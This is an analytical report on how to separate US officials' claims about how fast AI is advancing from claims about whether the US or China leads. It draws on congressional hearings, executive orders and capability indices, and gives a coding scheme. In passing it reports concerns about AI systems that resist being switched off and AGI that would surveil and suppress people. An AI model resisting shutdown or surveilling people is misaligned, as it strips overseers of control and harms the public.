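# Telling beliefs about the pace of AI from beliefs about US–China standing in official texts

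## What are the two beliefs, and which official texts express them?

Officials in the United States make two kinds of statements about artificial intelligence (AI) that are easy to confuse. Some are about how quickly AI systems are gaining new abilities. Others are about whether the United States or China has the better systems, and by how much. Congress and the White House have produced many statements of both kinds since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The two often appear in the same speech, and a reader who mistakes one for the other will misjudge what the speaker believes.

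On 25 July 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, spoke about the pace of AI when he opened a hearing of the technology subcommittee he chaired. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the printed record of that hearing, quotes him as saying that AI development was "not only stunningly fast, it has also accelerated at a stunning pace". Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, spoke about US standing when he opened a hearing on 25 June 2025, transcribed in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). He said that "the United States currently leads in AI talent, research, and infrastructure", and that the lead was under relentless pressure.

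The two men proposed different measures. Blumenthal wanted a new regulatory agency, licences for companies doing high-risk development, testing by independent third parties, and research into countermeasures against systems that resist being switched off. He would have had the same reasons for these measures if no Chinese laboratory existed. Moolenaar wanted "airtight" export controls and was promoting the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location verification on advanced AI chips and to make US companies alert the government when they detect diversion. His measures hold back a rival but do nothing about an American model that helps someone make a pathogen, and they could appeal to a person who expected AI to improve slowly for decades.

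Belief and policy are only loosely connected, though, so one shouldn't infer a person's beliefs from the policies they support. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, told the House Science Committee in June 2023 that the United States led the world in AI. He argued that this lead was a reason for safety rules, because a major accident could erase it, much as nuclear accidents set back nuclear power. Matheny started with roughly the same belief as Moolenaar but supported a policy much closer to Blumenthal's. His full testimony is in Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*.

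### The terms

A *pace claim* is a statement about how fast AI capabilities are advancing, regardless of who builds them. A *standing claim* is a statement about which country is ahead in AI, or by how much. Blumenthal's sentence is a pace claim, and Moolenaar's is a standing claim.

A *leadership goal* is a statement that a country should or must lead. It sounds like a standing claim but differs from one, because a country that has fallen behind can hold the goal as firmly as one that is in front. Moolenaar said within a few minutes both that the United States leads and that it must lead. Officials can also tie a leadership goal to a pace claim. President Joe Biden stated in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), that the "rapid speed" of AI progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment",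 a sentence that doesn't address who was leading when he signed it.

One speaker can express all three in the same remarks. Representative Frank Lucas, who chaired the hearing at which Matheny testified, spoke in his opening remarks of the rapid pace of progress in the field, the need to keep the United States in the lead, and a narrowing gap between American and Chinese research.

A *timeline* is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Claims about pace usually don't include one. Someone can find progress stunningly fast and have no opinion about what will be possible in 2027. Blumenthal did give a timeline secondhand when he said that several of his witnesses expected some of the most severe biological dangers within two years. Timelines are also commonly given for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that matches human experts across most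 cognitive work. Official definitions vary. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, described AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention, which adds independence to the usual definition. A *timeline revision* is a change in such an estimate, and identifying one requires two estimates from the same person or body.

*Competition framing* means presenting AI chiefly as a contest between countries, so that a policy is good if it helps to win. Speakers can adopt it whether or not they say who is ahead. Moolenaar did so when he compared AI to the space race and spoke of a new Cold War. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, was a witness that day and challenged this framing. He told the committee that the country was in two races. The first was with China, for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage.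 The second, which he described as "humanity against time", was toward superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

### Who writes each kind of text, and whose view it carries

An *official text* here means a hearing record, strategy, executive order, commissioned report or assessment that a government body issues or receives. Very different people write these texts.

A hearing record contains several documents, starting with the chair's opening statement. According to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a checklist from the Congressional Research Service, staff first prepare a memorandum to the chair on the hearing's purpose, possible witnesses and "political considerations". They later prepare opening statements for the chair, the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) and other senators. An opening statement therefore gives the position one member wants on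 the public record, possibly in an aide's words, and does not commit other members to it. Krishnamoorthi spoke straight after Moolenaar and argued that nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, before knowing that it is safe.

Even the words under a senator's name may be someone else's. Blumenthal opened his first AI hearing, on 16 May 2023, by playing a recording of a clone of his voice reading a script by ChatGPT. The script included a line about what happens "when technology outpaces regulation". He disowned the words immediately afterwards, but they appear under his opening statement in that day's volume, another of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) records. Someone searching the volume for senators' claims about pace could easily include that line by mistake.

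Witnesses write their own testimony. Heitshusen (2017), in *Senate Committee Hearings*, explains that Senate witnesses generally file a written statement at least a day ahead and then give a short oral summary. Committees seldom limit the length of the written statement, so it is the fuller evidence of what a witness thinks. House practice is similar, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015), but witnesses from outside government must also disclose recent federal grants and contracts, which helps members judge the testimony. Senate staff choose witnesses together with committee leaders, executive branch officials and others prominent on the issue, and the minority party can usually insist on a day for its own witnesses. The range of forecasts in a hearing record therefore depends heavily on who was invited.

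A witness's forecast in a hearing record doesn't show what the committee believes. Beall told the Select Committee that nobody knows the timeline, then described what he called the San Francisco consensus, that very advanced capabilities may arrive sooner than anyone is prepared for. The transcript therefore contains a witness's report of other people's opinion, which is not evidence that Congress expects AGI soon. A member can adopt a witness's forecast, as Blumenthal did when he repeated the two-year figure and added that the time might be shorter. The estimate is then evidence of what Blumenthal believes, but not of what Josh Hawley believes. Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, spoke next and talked about workers, children and the power of large companies.

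Questions need more caution than either kind of statement. Staff often draft them, and Heitshusen lists building a public record among their purposes, along with clarifying what a witness has said. A senator may put a premise to a witness to have it confirmed or rejected. In the House, each member has only five minutes per witness in the first round, which favours short, loaded questions. Answers should be attributed to the witness. House rules require a substantially verbatim transcript, in which speakers may correct only technical, grammatical and typographical errors.

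The Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the U.S. Senate* (2010) describes how staff may draft further questions after a hearing. Witnesses answer these in writing for the record. Their answers tend to get less attention than the televised exchange, although witnesses have had time to think and perhaps to consult a lawyer. Four senators sent written questions to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, after the May 2023 hearing.

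Committees also print material that outsiders submit, which can be much longer than the hearing itself. In the May 2023 volume, the spoken hearing takes up at most the first 56 pages, while a report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy organisation, runs from page 190 to page 1455. A word count of the whole volume therefore mostly measures that report.

An executive order is a directive from the President, but the President seldom writes it. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) describes the usual process. An agency official or another executive officer writes a draft, either because the President asked for it or because an agency wants a policy that it cannot impose on other agencies. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget and coordination office, circulates the draft to interested agencies, which argue over the exact wording, often through three or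 more drafts. Justice Department lawyers then review its form and legality, and the White House staff secretary checks that the relevant offices agree before the President decides whether to sign. President John F. Kennedy set the formal part of this process in Executive Order 11030, *Preparation, presentation, filing, and publication of Executive orders and proclamations* (Office of the Federal Register, 1962). Presidents have skipped it for some important orders, and the 1962 order sets no penalty for doing so.

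Each order must cite the authority behind it, and it has legal effect only if it rests on a power from the Constitution or Congress. Claims about speed and rank tend to appear in the opening "purpose" section, where they justify the directions to agencies that come later. Biden's sentence about rapid speed, for example, is in section 1. A signed order gives the administration's agreed position, so it is better evidence of what several agencies were prepared to let the President say than of what he privately expects.

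In Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), President Donald Trump gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to produce an AI action plan, in coordination with the budget director and other senior officials. The order also set the plan's goal, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Because that goal was set before the drafting began, its presence in the finished plan doesn't show that the drafters reached it by weighing the evidence.

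Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000, and congressional leaders of both parties appoint its twelve members. Its annual report gives the commissioners' view to Congress, which can ignore it. An intelligence assessment gives the judgement of analysts, coordinated among agencies. The best-known public one, the Annual Threat Assessment from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes threats without recommending policy. The commission exists to study relations with China, and the threat assessment covers dangers to the United States, many of them foreign, so both would probably cover Chinese AI at length even in a year when nobody's opinion had changed. The same is true of Moolenaar's panel, whose full name includes "Strategic Competition".

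### The events and the texts in order

The reference points are four model announcements. ChatGPT brought language models to a mass public, and GPT-4 was a more capable successor model from OpenAI. OpenAI's o3 was a "reasoning" model, built to work through a problem at length before answering. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, competed with leading American models at a lower cost, according to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank.

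Dating the texts takes some care. The government did not print the records of the May and July 2023 Senate hearings until 2024, and the May volume includes a letter written six days after the hearing. Hendrix's page dates the House Science hearing to Thursday 22 July 2023, but this must be a mistake for 22 June, because he posted the transcript on 25 June. Blumenthal's subcommittee met again on 12 September 2023, with executives from Nvidia and Microsoft among the witnesses, as Miller (2023) noted in *Transcript*. It heard former OpenAI and Google staff on 17 September 2024, in a session that Hendrix (2024) covered in *Transcript*. The R Street Institute gives the dates of the three House hearings to which it sent a witness in the spring of 2025. Orders are listed below by the date they were signed.

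| Date | Event or text | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Model |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Model |
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee, rules for AI | Hearing |
| 22 June 2023 | House Science Committee, AI and the national interest | Hearing |
| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee, principles for regulation | Hearing |
| 12 September 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee, oversight of AI | Hearing |
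| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 (Biden) | Executive order |
| 17 September 2024 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee, insiders' perspectives | Hearing |
| October 2024 | National security memorandum on AI (Biden) | Presidential directive |
| November 2024 | US-China Commission's annual report | Commission report |
| December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 | Model |
| 14 January 2025 | Executive Order 14141, AI infrastructure (Biden) | Executive order |
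| 20 January 2025 | Executive Order 14148 revokes Order 14110 (Trump) | Executive order |
| Late January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Model |
| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 (Trump) | Executive order |
| March 2025 | Annual Threat Assessment | Intelligence assessment |
| 8 April 2025 | House Science subcommittee, DeepSeek | Hearing |
| 21 May 2025 | House Energy and Commerce subcommittee, AI regulation | Hearing |
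| 5 June 2025 | House Oversight Committee, AI in government | Hearing |
| 25 June 2025 | House Select Committee, why US AI must lead | Hearing |
| July 2025 | America's AI Action Plan (White House) | Strategy |

Dating errors matter most for January 2025. Trump signed Order 14179 within days of R1's launch, but the Federal Register did not print it until 31 January. Anyone who uses the printed date will place the order after the surprise over DeepSeek and may read it as a response. Trump had already revoked Biden's Order 14110 on 20 January, through Order 14148, not Order 14179, according to the notes in the U.S. Code.

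## Can one belief change without the other?

Pace and standing are different quantities, so a person can revise a belief about one without changing their belief about the other. Suppose there were a single scale of AI capability, and let U(t) and C(t) be the scores of the best American and best Chinese models at time t. The frontier is the higher of the two scores, and pace is how fast it rises, in points per year. The *capability gap* is U(t) − C(t), in points. The *lag* is how long ago the leader had the follower's current score, usually measured in months. If China trails by a lag of L, then C(t) = U(t − L).

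If the American frontier rises steadily, the gap is whatever the United States gained during the lag:

gap = pace × lag

When growth is uneven, the formula still holds if "pace" means the average pace over the period of the lag.

A Chinese model that scores below the best American one shortens China's lag without advancing the frontier. If a Chinese model took the lead, Chinese progress would also start to determine how fast the frontier advances.

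People also make different claims about pace. "AI is advancing fast" means the pace is high. "AI is accelerating" means the pace is rising. "AI is advancing faster than expected" compares the pace with an earlier forecast, which the speaker may never have written down. Someone who forecast 15 points a year and then sees 15 points a year has no reason to revise the forecast, even if the new models are impressive.

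### An example in points and months

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests of AI models into one figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. By this index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over those years, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

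Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. A lag of eight months makes a gap of 10 points at the faster pace and about 5 points at the slower one. Halving the lag to four months at the faster pace also makes the gap 5 points, with no change in how quickly the frontier is rising. Someone who knows only that the gap is 5 points therefore can't work out either the pace or the lag.

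A change in pace can affect the gap and the lag differently. Suppose the frontier speeds up from 8 to 15 points a year while China is eight months behind. If Chinese laboratories follow the same path eight months later, the lag stays at eight months and the gap grows from about 5 points to 10. If laboratories in both countries speed up on the same day, the gap stays at about 5 points and the lag falls to a little over four months. In the second case, one official could truthfully say that the gap hasn't changed, and another that China has almost halved its lag.

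In 2026, the gap between the US and China narrowed while the pace of AI progress stayed roughly steady. In late April, the best American score on the index was 161.7 and the best Chinese score was 151.0. By mid-July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the scores were 162.5 and 157.3, which cut the gap from about 11 points to about 5. The American score was still within the range Epoch AI gives for its trend line, which rises by 14 points a year from September 2024. Someone reading these figures had good reason to change their beliefs about US–China standing, but little reason to change their beliefs about pace.

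These numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives 90% intervals of 6 to 11 and 13 to 18 points a year for the two rates, and the change of pace could have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024. The paper also tested the finding on other measures, including a combined index of mathematics tests, and some of them show a similar break. But companies train models with tests like these in mind, so part of the acceleration may reflect improvement at taking tests. The size of a point on the index also depends on the statistical model behind the scale, so it isn't a fixed unit like a metre.

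Measured gaps and lags don't always fit the formula either. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag should produce a gap of less than 5 points. This is probably partly because companies release models every few months, so the best score rises in jumps rather than steadily.

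### Where the eight months come from

The figure of about eight months comes from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in April 2026 and estimated how far it trailed the frontier. NIST, the centre's parent agency, lists "the state of international AI competition" among the things the centre must assess. The centre's reports, like those of the US-China Commission, would therefore probably contain claims about US–China standing in any year.

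The centre's method assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and it estimates both from test results. The lag estimate uses 16 sets of tests and 35 models, and gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each additional 200 points in a model's score triples its odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12 times V4 Pro's.

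This scale differs from Epoch's, so its 460 points can't be compared with Epoch's 10. Gaps in months are easier to compare, and the two sources roughly agree on them. In Epoch AI's table, V4 Pro scored 149.2, just under GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 and its more powerful Pro version 161.7, so V4 Pro was either 9.4 or 12.5 points behind, depending on which model counts as the frontier. The formula's estimate of 10 points falls between those two figures.

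In the same table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored higher, at 151.0. C(t) is the score of the best Chinese model, so V4 Pro's score isn't C(t) on this index. CAISI said only that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated.

The choice of tests matters more than the choice of scale. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. On a public science test that DeepSeek also reported, CAISI found only a small gap, with V4 Pro scoring 90% and GPT-5.5 scoring 96%. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and a company can't easily train for tests it has never seen. Eight months is therefore the more credible figure, though both figures are fair summaries of the tests behind them.

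"Behind" can also mean two things. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous commentator, distinguishes a backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level, from a forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Looking back, scaling01 put Kimi K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. Looking forward, scaling01 expected the fastest-improving Chinese laboratories to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview more than eight months after its release. The second number is a forecast of Chinese progress. An official who says that China is "eight months from catching up" is also making a forecast, but CAISI's eight-month figure is not one.

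Two weeks after the centre's report, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) cited its eight-month figure as a sign that the American lead may be slim. The newsletter also reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected a protocol with China on AI safety, which he thought possible only because the United States was ahead. Whether an eight-month lead is slim depends on the pace of AI progress, since eight months of progress meant about 5 points on the index at the 2023 rate and about 10 at the later rate.

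### What GPT-4, o3 and R1 were evidence of

These three models gave a careful reader different reasons to change their mind.

| Model | Expected pace | US–China lag | Cost of a given capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Higher, for anyone who had expected slower progress | Longer, though its length became clear only in 2024 | Little evidence |
| o3 (announced December 2024, released April 2025) | Higher, unless the reader had already allowed for o1 | Longer for a time, as a new American high | Little evidence |
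| R1 (January 2025) | No direct change, and perhaps a small rise because of lower costs | Shorter | Lower |

GPT-4 scored about 126 on the index, against about 119 for GPT-3.5 a year earlier. That 7-point rise is close to the 8 points a year that Epoch AI later fitted to the period. GPT-4 would not have surprised someone who already expected that rate, but it should have shifted the view of anyone who thought language models were nearing their limits. People could learn less about China from its release in March 2023, because nobody could yet measure how long Chinese models would take to catch up. Epoch AI found that none surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months later.

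How surprising o3 was depends almost entirely on what people expected beforehand. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, and the full o1 followed in December. Epoch AI fitted one trend line to models without this kind of reasoning and another to models with it. Extended to April 2025, the first line gives a score of about 136 and the second about 146 (90% range 143 to 149). The released version of o3 scored 147. A forecast that ignored the September models would therefore have been 11 points too low, while one that took them into account would have been about one point too low. Epoch fitted both lines afterwards, so they are only a proxy for what people expected at the time.

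A second measure also shows a large step. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the METR results that Epoch AI reproduces, o1 managed tasks of 39 minutes and o3 managed tasks of 91 minutes. This step was evidence about pace, and it also widened the American lead, because it raised U and left C unchanged. As of December 2025, Epoch AI had found no Chinese model that surpassed o3. The length of the lag depends on whether it is counted from OpenAI's announcement of o3 or from the model's release four months later.

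R1 did the reverse, raising C by more than 6 points without raising U. DeepSeek's previous model, V3, scored 133.1 in late December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 less than four weeks later. The best American model, o1, had already scored 142.7. METR's results also put R1 behind o1, at 27 minutes against 39, although the margins of error overlap. R1's scores therefore gave a reader who already knew about o1 a strong reason to think that China was closer behind, but no reason to expect AGI sooner.

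R1 was also evidence about how much computation it takes to train a capable model. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Most of that comes from multiplying six operations by the 37 billion parameters active at a time and by the 14.8 trillion pieces of training text. The estimate for GPT-4, which scored more than 13 points lower, is about five times as high, at 2.1 × 10²⁵. That figure is uncertain enough that R1 may have needed anything from a tenth to half as much computation as GPT-4. R1 also came out 22 months after GPT-4, and developers were finding more efficient methods throughout that time. R1 clearly took less computation to train than GPT-4, but it is harder to say whether it took less than one should have expected by January 2025.

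Lower costs do affect the pace of AI progress. If a given capability takes less computation, a company with many more chips than DeepSeek can use the same methods to build something better. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1, so more researchers could study and improve it. And R1 came close to o1 within about four months of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which suggested that the approach was easy to reproduce. These are reasons to expect somewhat faster progress. But if the leading American companies already had equally efficient methods in private, R1 corrected outsiders' beliefs about cost and did little to speed up progress at the frontier.

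### Ahead in what?

So far, "standing" in this report has meant having the best model. Officials also use "ahead" for chips, electricity, customers and robots, and which country is ahead depends on which of these they mean. Mark Beall saw two races, but Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the House Select Committee on 16 April 2026 that the contest with China alone had several dimensions.

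The United States leads most clearly in models and computing power. Chan estimated that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the best American ones. He noted that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. China has the advantage in electricity, having added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Over four years, it built as much capacity as the entire US grid has.

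Chips, adoption and robotics can each support opposite claims:

- A single Chinese AI chip performs far worse than Nvidia's best, and Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Yet Chinese chips took 41% of China's own market in 2025, where Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023. An official can cite the first fact to show that China is behind and the second to show that it is becoming self-sufficient.
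- Developers have downloaded more Chinese models than American ones from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. American companies earn much more directly from the use of their models.
- Unitree, a Chinese company, made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. American companies lead in driverless cars and in the AI models that control robots, but Chan thought that they might struggle to manufacture at the same scale.

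U and C, as defined above, are lists of scores. One country is ahead without qualification only if it leads on every item. Otherwise the speaker has to decide how much each item matters, and few explain how they decided. Chan did explain, saying he thought the long-run winner would be the country that best turns AI into economic and social gains, which gives a lot of weight to adoption and manufacturing. He also said that if only computing power and the race to AGI mattered, the United States would have "the decisive advantage".

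A belief about pace can affect a belief about standing by changing which strengths seem to matter most. Someone who expects AGI within a few years has reason to care most about the best models and the chips behind them, and will conclude that the United States is ahead. Someone who expects it to take decades has reason to care more about electricity, factories and everyday use, and could conclude from the same facts that China is ahead. A person who revises their timeline may therefore change their mind about which country is ahead without learning anything new about either.

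## How is a sentence sorted into one belief or the other?

Two people reading the same hearing transcript will sort its sentences differently unless they agree on rules first. Researchers who study texts this way write the rules in a *codebook* and call the readers who apply them *coders*. In *Content Analysis* (1980), a standard textbook on the method, Klaus Krippendorff asks for results that are replicable, meaning that other coders with the same rules would get them too, and valid, meaning true of whatever the texts are evidence for.

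In the codebook below, the unit is one statement by one speaker, usually a sentence. Coders may read the surrounding paragraph, or the question the statement answers, to find out what "it" or "this race" refers to, but they label only the statement.

Each sentence needs its own label because one speaker's remarks can differ. Mark Beall told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in June 2025 that nobody knew on what timelines AGI might arrive. Later that morning he said superintelligence "could come about in the next several years". The first remark gives no timeline and the second gives a loose one, so a single label for Beall would be wrong for one of them.

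Coders also have to check who is speaking. The transcript of that hearing shows Representative Dusty Johnson asking whether the location of data centres matters and then answering "Yes, sir" himself, but the reply is almost certainly Beall's. Nimitz Tech, a newsletter that summarises hearings, credits Representative Ro Khanna with a worry about people becoming "unemployable", but in the transcript the speaker is Beall.

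### Five questions to ask of a statement

Coders ask these questions in order:

1. **Is the speaker describing something or stating a goal?** "Must", "should" and "has to" usually mark a goal. If the goal is for a country to lead, label it a leadership goal. If the speaker is describing a rival's goal, record it as the rival's.
2. **Does the speaker give a rate, date or level for AI capability?** A rate of improvement makes the statement a pace claim. So does a level of capability tied to a time, and this is also a timeline if the time is more definite than "soon". A level with no time attached is not enough.
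3. **Does the speaker compare countries?** Saying who is ahead, by how much, or that one country is catching up makes the statement a standing claim. Note what the lead is in.
4. **Does the speaker state or imply an earlier expectation?** If so, record whose it was. A timeline revision still requires two estimates from the same person or body.
5. **Is the view the speaker's own?** If the speaker is passing on someone else's view, mark it as reported, unless the speaker endorses it.

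A statement can have more than one label. Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, said in July 2025 that leading AI companies "may soon achieve self-improving AI" and that the United States "must reach this threshold first". His sentence, in the committee's *The Global AI Race Is Moving Much Faster Than Many Think* (2025), is both a pace claim and a leadership goal.

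Words about speed cause many of the mistakes, because officials use them for many things besides AI capability. None of the following three statements is a pace claim. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told senators on 8 May 2025 that the US–China race for influence would probably "be won by the fastest first mover". His written testimony, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), shows that he meant the speed at which each country spreads its technology abroad. At the same hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said "we need to move fast" about setting export rules and passing bills. Representative Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, told the select committee that Chinese laboratories were replicating American innovations "at an alarming pace", which refers to the speed of copying.

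Dates can be misleading in the same way. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the select committee two estimates that mentioned 2027. The first was a timeline for "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre and believed could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. The second was a forecast of the AI industry's demand for electricity, which he estimated would reach 50 gigawatts by 2027.

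A length of time in a sentence may describe how far one country lags behind another, rather than the pace of AI. When Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, asked how far ahead the United States was, Sam Altman said it was "very hard to say how far ahead we are", according to Fox Business' *US barely ahead of China in artificial intelligence arms race*. He then settled on "not a huge amount of time", according to the Tampa Free Press' *US Warned*. Altman was making a claim about standing in units of time. In his opening remarks that day, he had said that America was leading "so significantly", which is also a claim about standing but gives a different impression of the size of the lead. Coders should record both claims and take neither from the headline, since "barely ahead" is stronger than anything in Altman's answer.

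Clark repeated his timeline several times in one morning. He said that the technology "could be buildable" by late 2026 or early 2027, that extremely powerful systems would be built in about 18 months, that very powerful ones would arrive in "single-digit years", and finally that powerful AI "arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027". Some of these statements are firmer than others, but a witness who varies his wording over 90 minutes has not revised his forecast. Each statement gets its own label, but Clark is counted only once in a count of people with short timelines.

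A coder can easily read earlier expectations into a sentence that doesn't state them. Beall reported a San Francisco consensus, with AI arriving "sooner than anyone is prepared for". That phrase is about people's readiness, and people can be unready for something they have long predicted. Clark did describe a forecasting error, saying that every frontier company had underestimated its need for computing power for two and a half years. But a coder shouldn't record this as a surprise about capability, because the error was about demand for chips.

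An expectation can also turn out to be right. Defense One (2025) reported testimony by Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Hammond said that "current trend lines suggest" the inventor Ray Kurzweil "was dead on" in predicting human-level AI by 2029. Because Hammond endorsed Kurzweil's forecast, it counts as Hammond's own timeline. He was also saying that AI is on schedule, so he had no reason to revise his expectations.

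Other speakers pass on forecasts without endorsing them. Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET, a Georgetown University centre for technology and security policy, told a House subcommittee that the heads of leading AI companies expected AGI within two to five years. She then considered what would follow even if they were too optimistic, so her timeline is a reported one. A few lines later she made a pace claim of her own, calling it "cliched, but true" that AI is hard to govern because it moves so fast.

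Toner's range also combines forecasts that are worded differently. Her notes quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicting AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, most likely in 2026 or 2027. Altman expected AGI during the current president's term, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was three to five years away. The executives' own statements are a better source for studying their timelines.

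When Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, opened a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on 17 September 2025, she said that some experts thought AGI was "just a few years away" and others thought the "singularity" was decades away or impossible (House Oversight Committee, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025). She also said that nobody knows for certain. Coders should record two reported timelines and none for Mace herself.

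A statement by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is harder to sort. He told the select committee it was his "understanding" that AI systems "will soon have the capability" to do their own research and development. He had presumably learned this from someone else, but he named no source and presented it as his own belief, so it counts as his own claim about pace. It came just before a question about stopping Chinese systems from gaining the same ability, so a coder who labelled the whole exchange would probably notice only the competition with China.

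### The substitution test

A quick check for a statement that mentions both AI and a rival country is to delete the country, along with any words that make no sense without it, and see whether a claim about AI progress remains.

Without the comparison to rivals, John Moolenaar's statement that the United States currently leads in AI contains no claim about progress. Clark's timeline doesn't change, because he mentioned no rival in it. If an official said, "China will have AGI by 2028," removing China would still leave the implication that someone will have AGI by 2028. The sentence therefore contains a timeline, even though the speaker may have been thinking only about China. It isn't a standing claim, because it leaves open whether the United States would get there earlier.

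The test can't determine what "race" means. Beall (2025) used the word for both the race with China and the race toward superintelligence, so deleting "against China" from a sentence about a race doesn't show which one is meant.

A second check, which helps with some of these cases, is whether the statement could still be true next year if AI stopped improving tonight. Moolenaar's statement could, because a country can lead in a technology that has stalled, but Clark's could not, because he was predicting systems far beyond those of 2025.

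Beall drew nearly the same distinction when Representative Darin LaHood asked him about state AI laws. He said that both "absolute velocity" and "the relative velocity of each country" mattered in the race with China, and that the United States could accelerate, slow China down and "maintain that delta". His "absolute velocity" corresponds to pace and his "delta" to the capability gap.

### Four hard sentences

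Crawford's best-known sentence on the subject is "The global AI race against China is moving much faster than many think." It comes from a press statement after a briefing by industry experts, so no witness or colleague could ask what he meant. He may have meant that AI systems are improving faster than people expect (a pace claim) or that China is catching up faster than people expect (a standing claim).

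The title of the committee's own statement is the same phrase without "against China", and it is just as ambiguous. The rest of the text supports both readings. Crawford cited an expectation that self-improving AI would arrive soon, but he also wanted export controls to "maintain the U.S. infrastructure lead", so the best label is a mixed claim. He attributed the expectation to "many", whom he didn't identify, so this isn't evidence that he or his committee revised a timeline. Anyone counting pace claims should report totals with and without mixed claims.

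Raja Krishnamoorthi told the select committee that "China is making an all-out push to dominate AGI". This statement attributes a leadership goal to China, though it doesn't say who is ahead. It mentions AGI but doesn't express a belief about timelines, because it names a level of capability without a date, and a country can push hard for something that is two years away or forty. He went on to say that AGI of this kind would inevitably seek to "surveil and suppress us", which predicts how it would behave but not when it would exist. Krishnamoorthi was also working on an AGI safety bill, but that doesn't show when he expected AGI.

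Ted Cruz said in his opening remarks at the May 2025 hearing that "China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030". Although this sentence contains a country, a date and the word "lead", it reports a goal for China's rank, with 2030 as the deadline, so it is neither a pace claim nor a standing claim. In an op-ed that his Senate Commerce Committee republished as *Will AI’s Future be American?*, Cruz explained that China had set itself this goal eight years earlier. China could reach or miss it whether AI barely improved or advanced very quickly.

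The label is again a leadership goal attributed to China. The sentence could be read as an indirect standing claim if countries only aimed to lead when they weren't leading already, but they also aim to keep a lead, so the safer rule is to code what the speaker stated. One sentence earlier, Cruz had said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", which is a leadership goal of his own.

The end of Cruz's sentence also matters, because it shows that he had the use of AI in mind as well as the quality of the models. He said there that China was investing heavily in the adoption of AI in industries such as manufacturing and defence. Brown (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*, an Associated Press report, ended the quotation at "2030", so a coder working from that report would not see this part.

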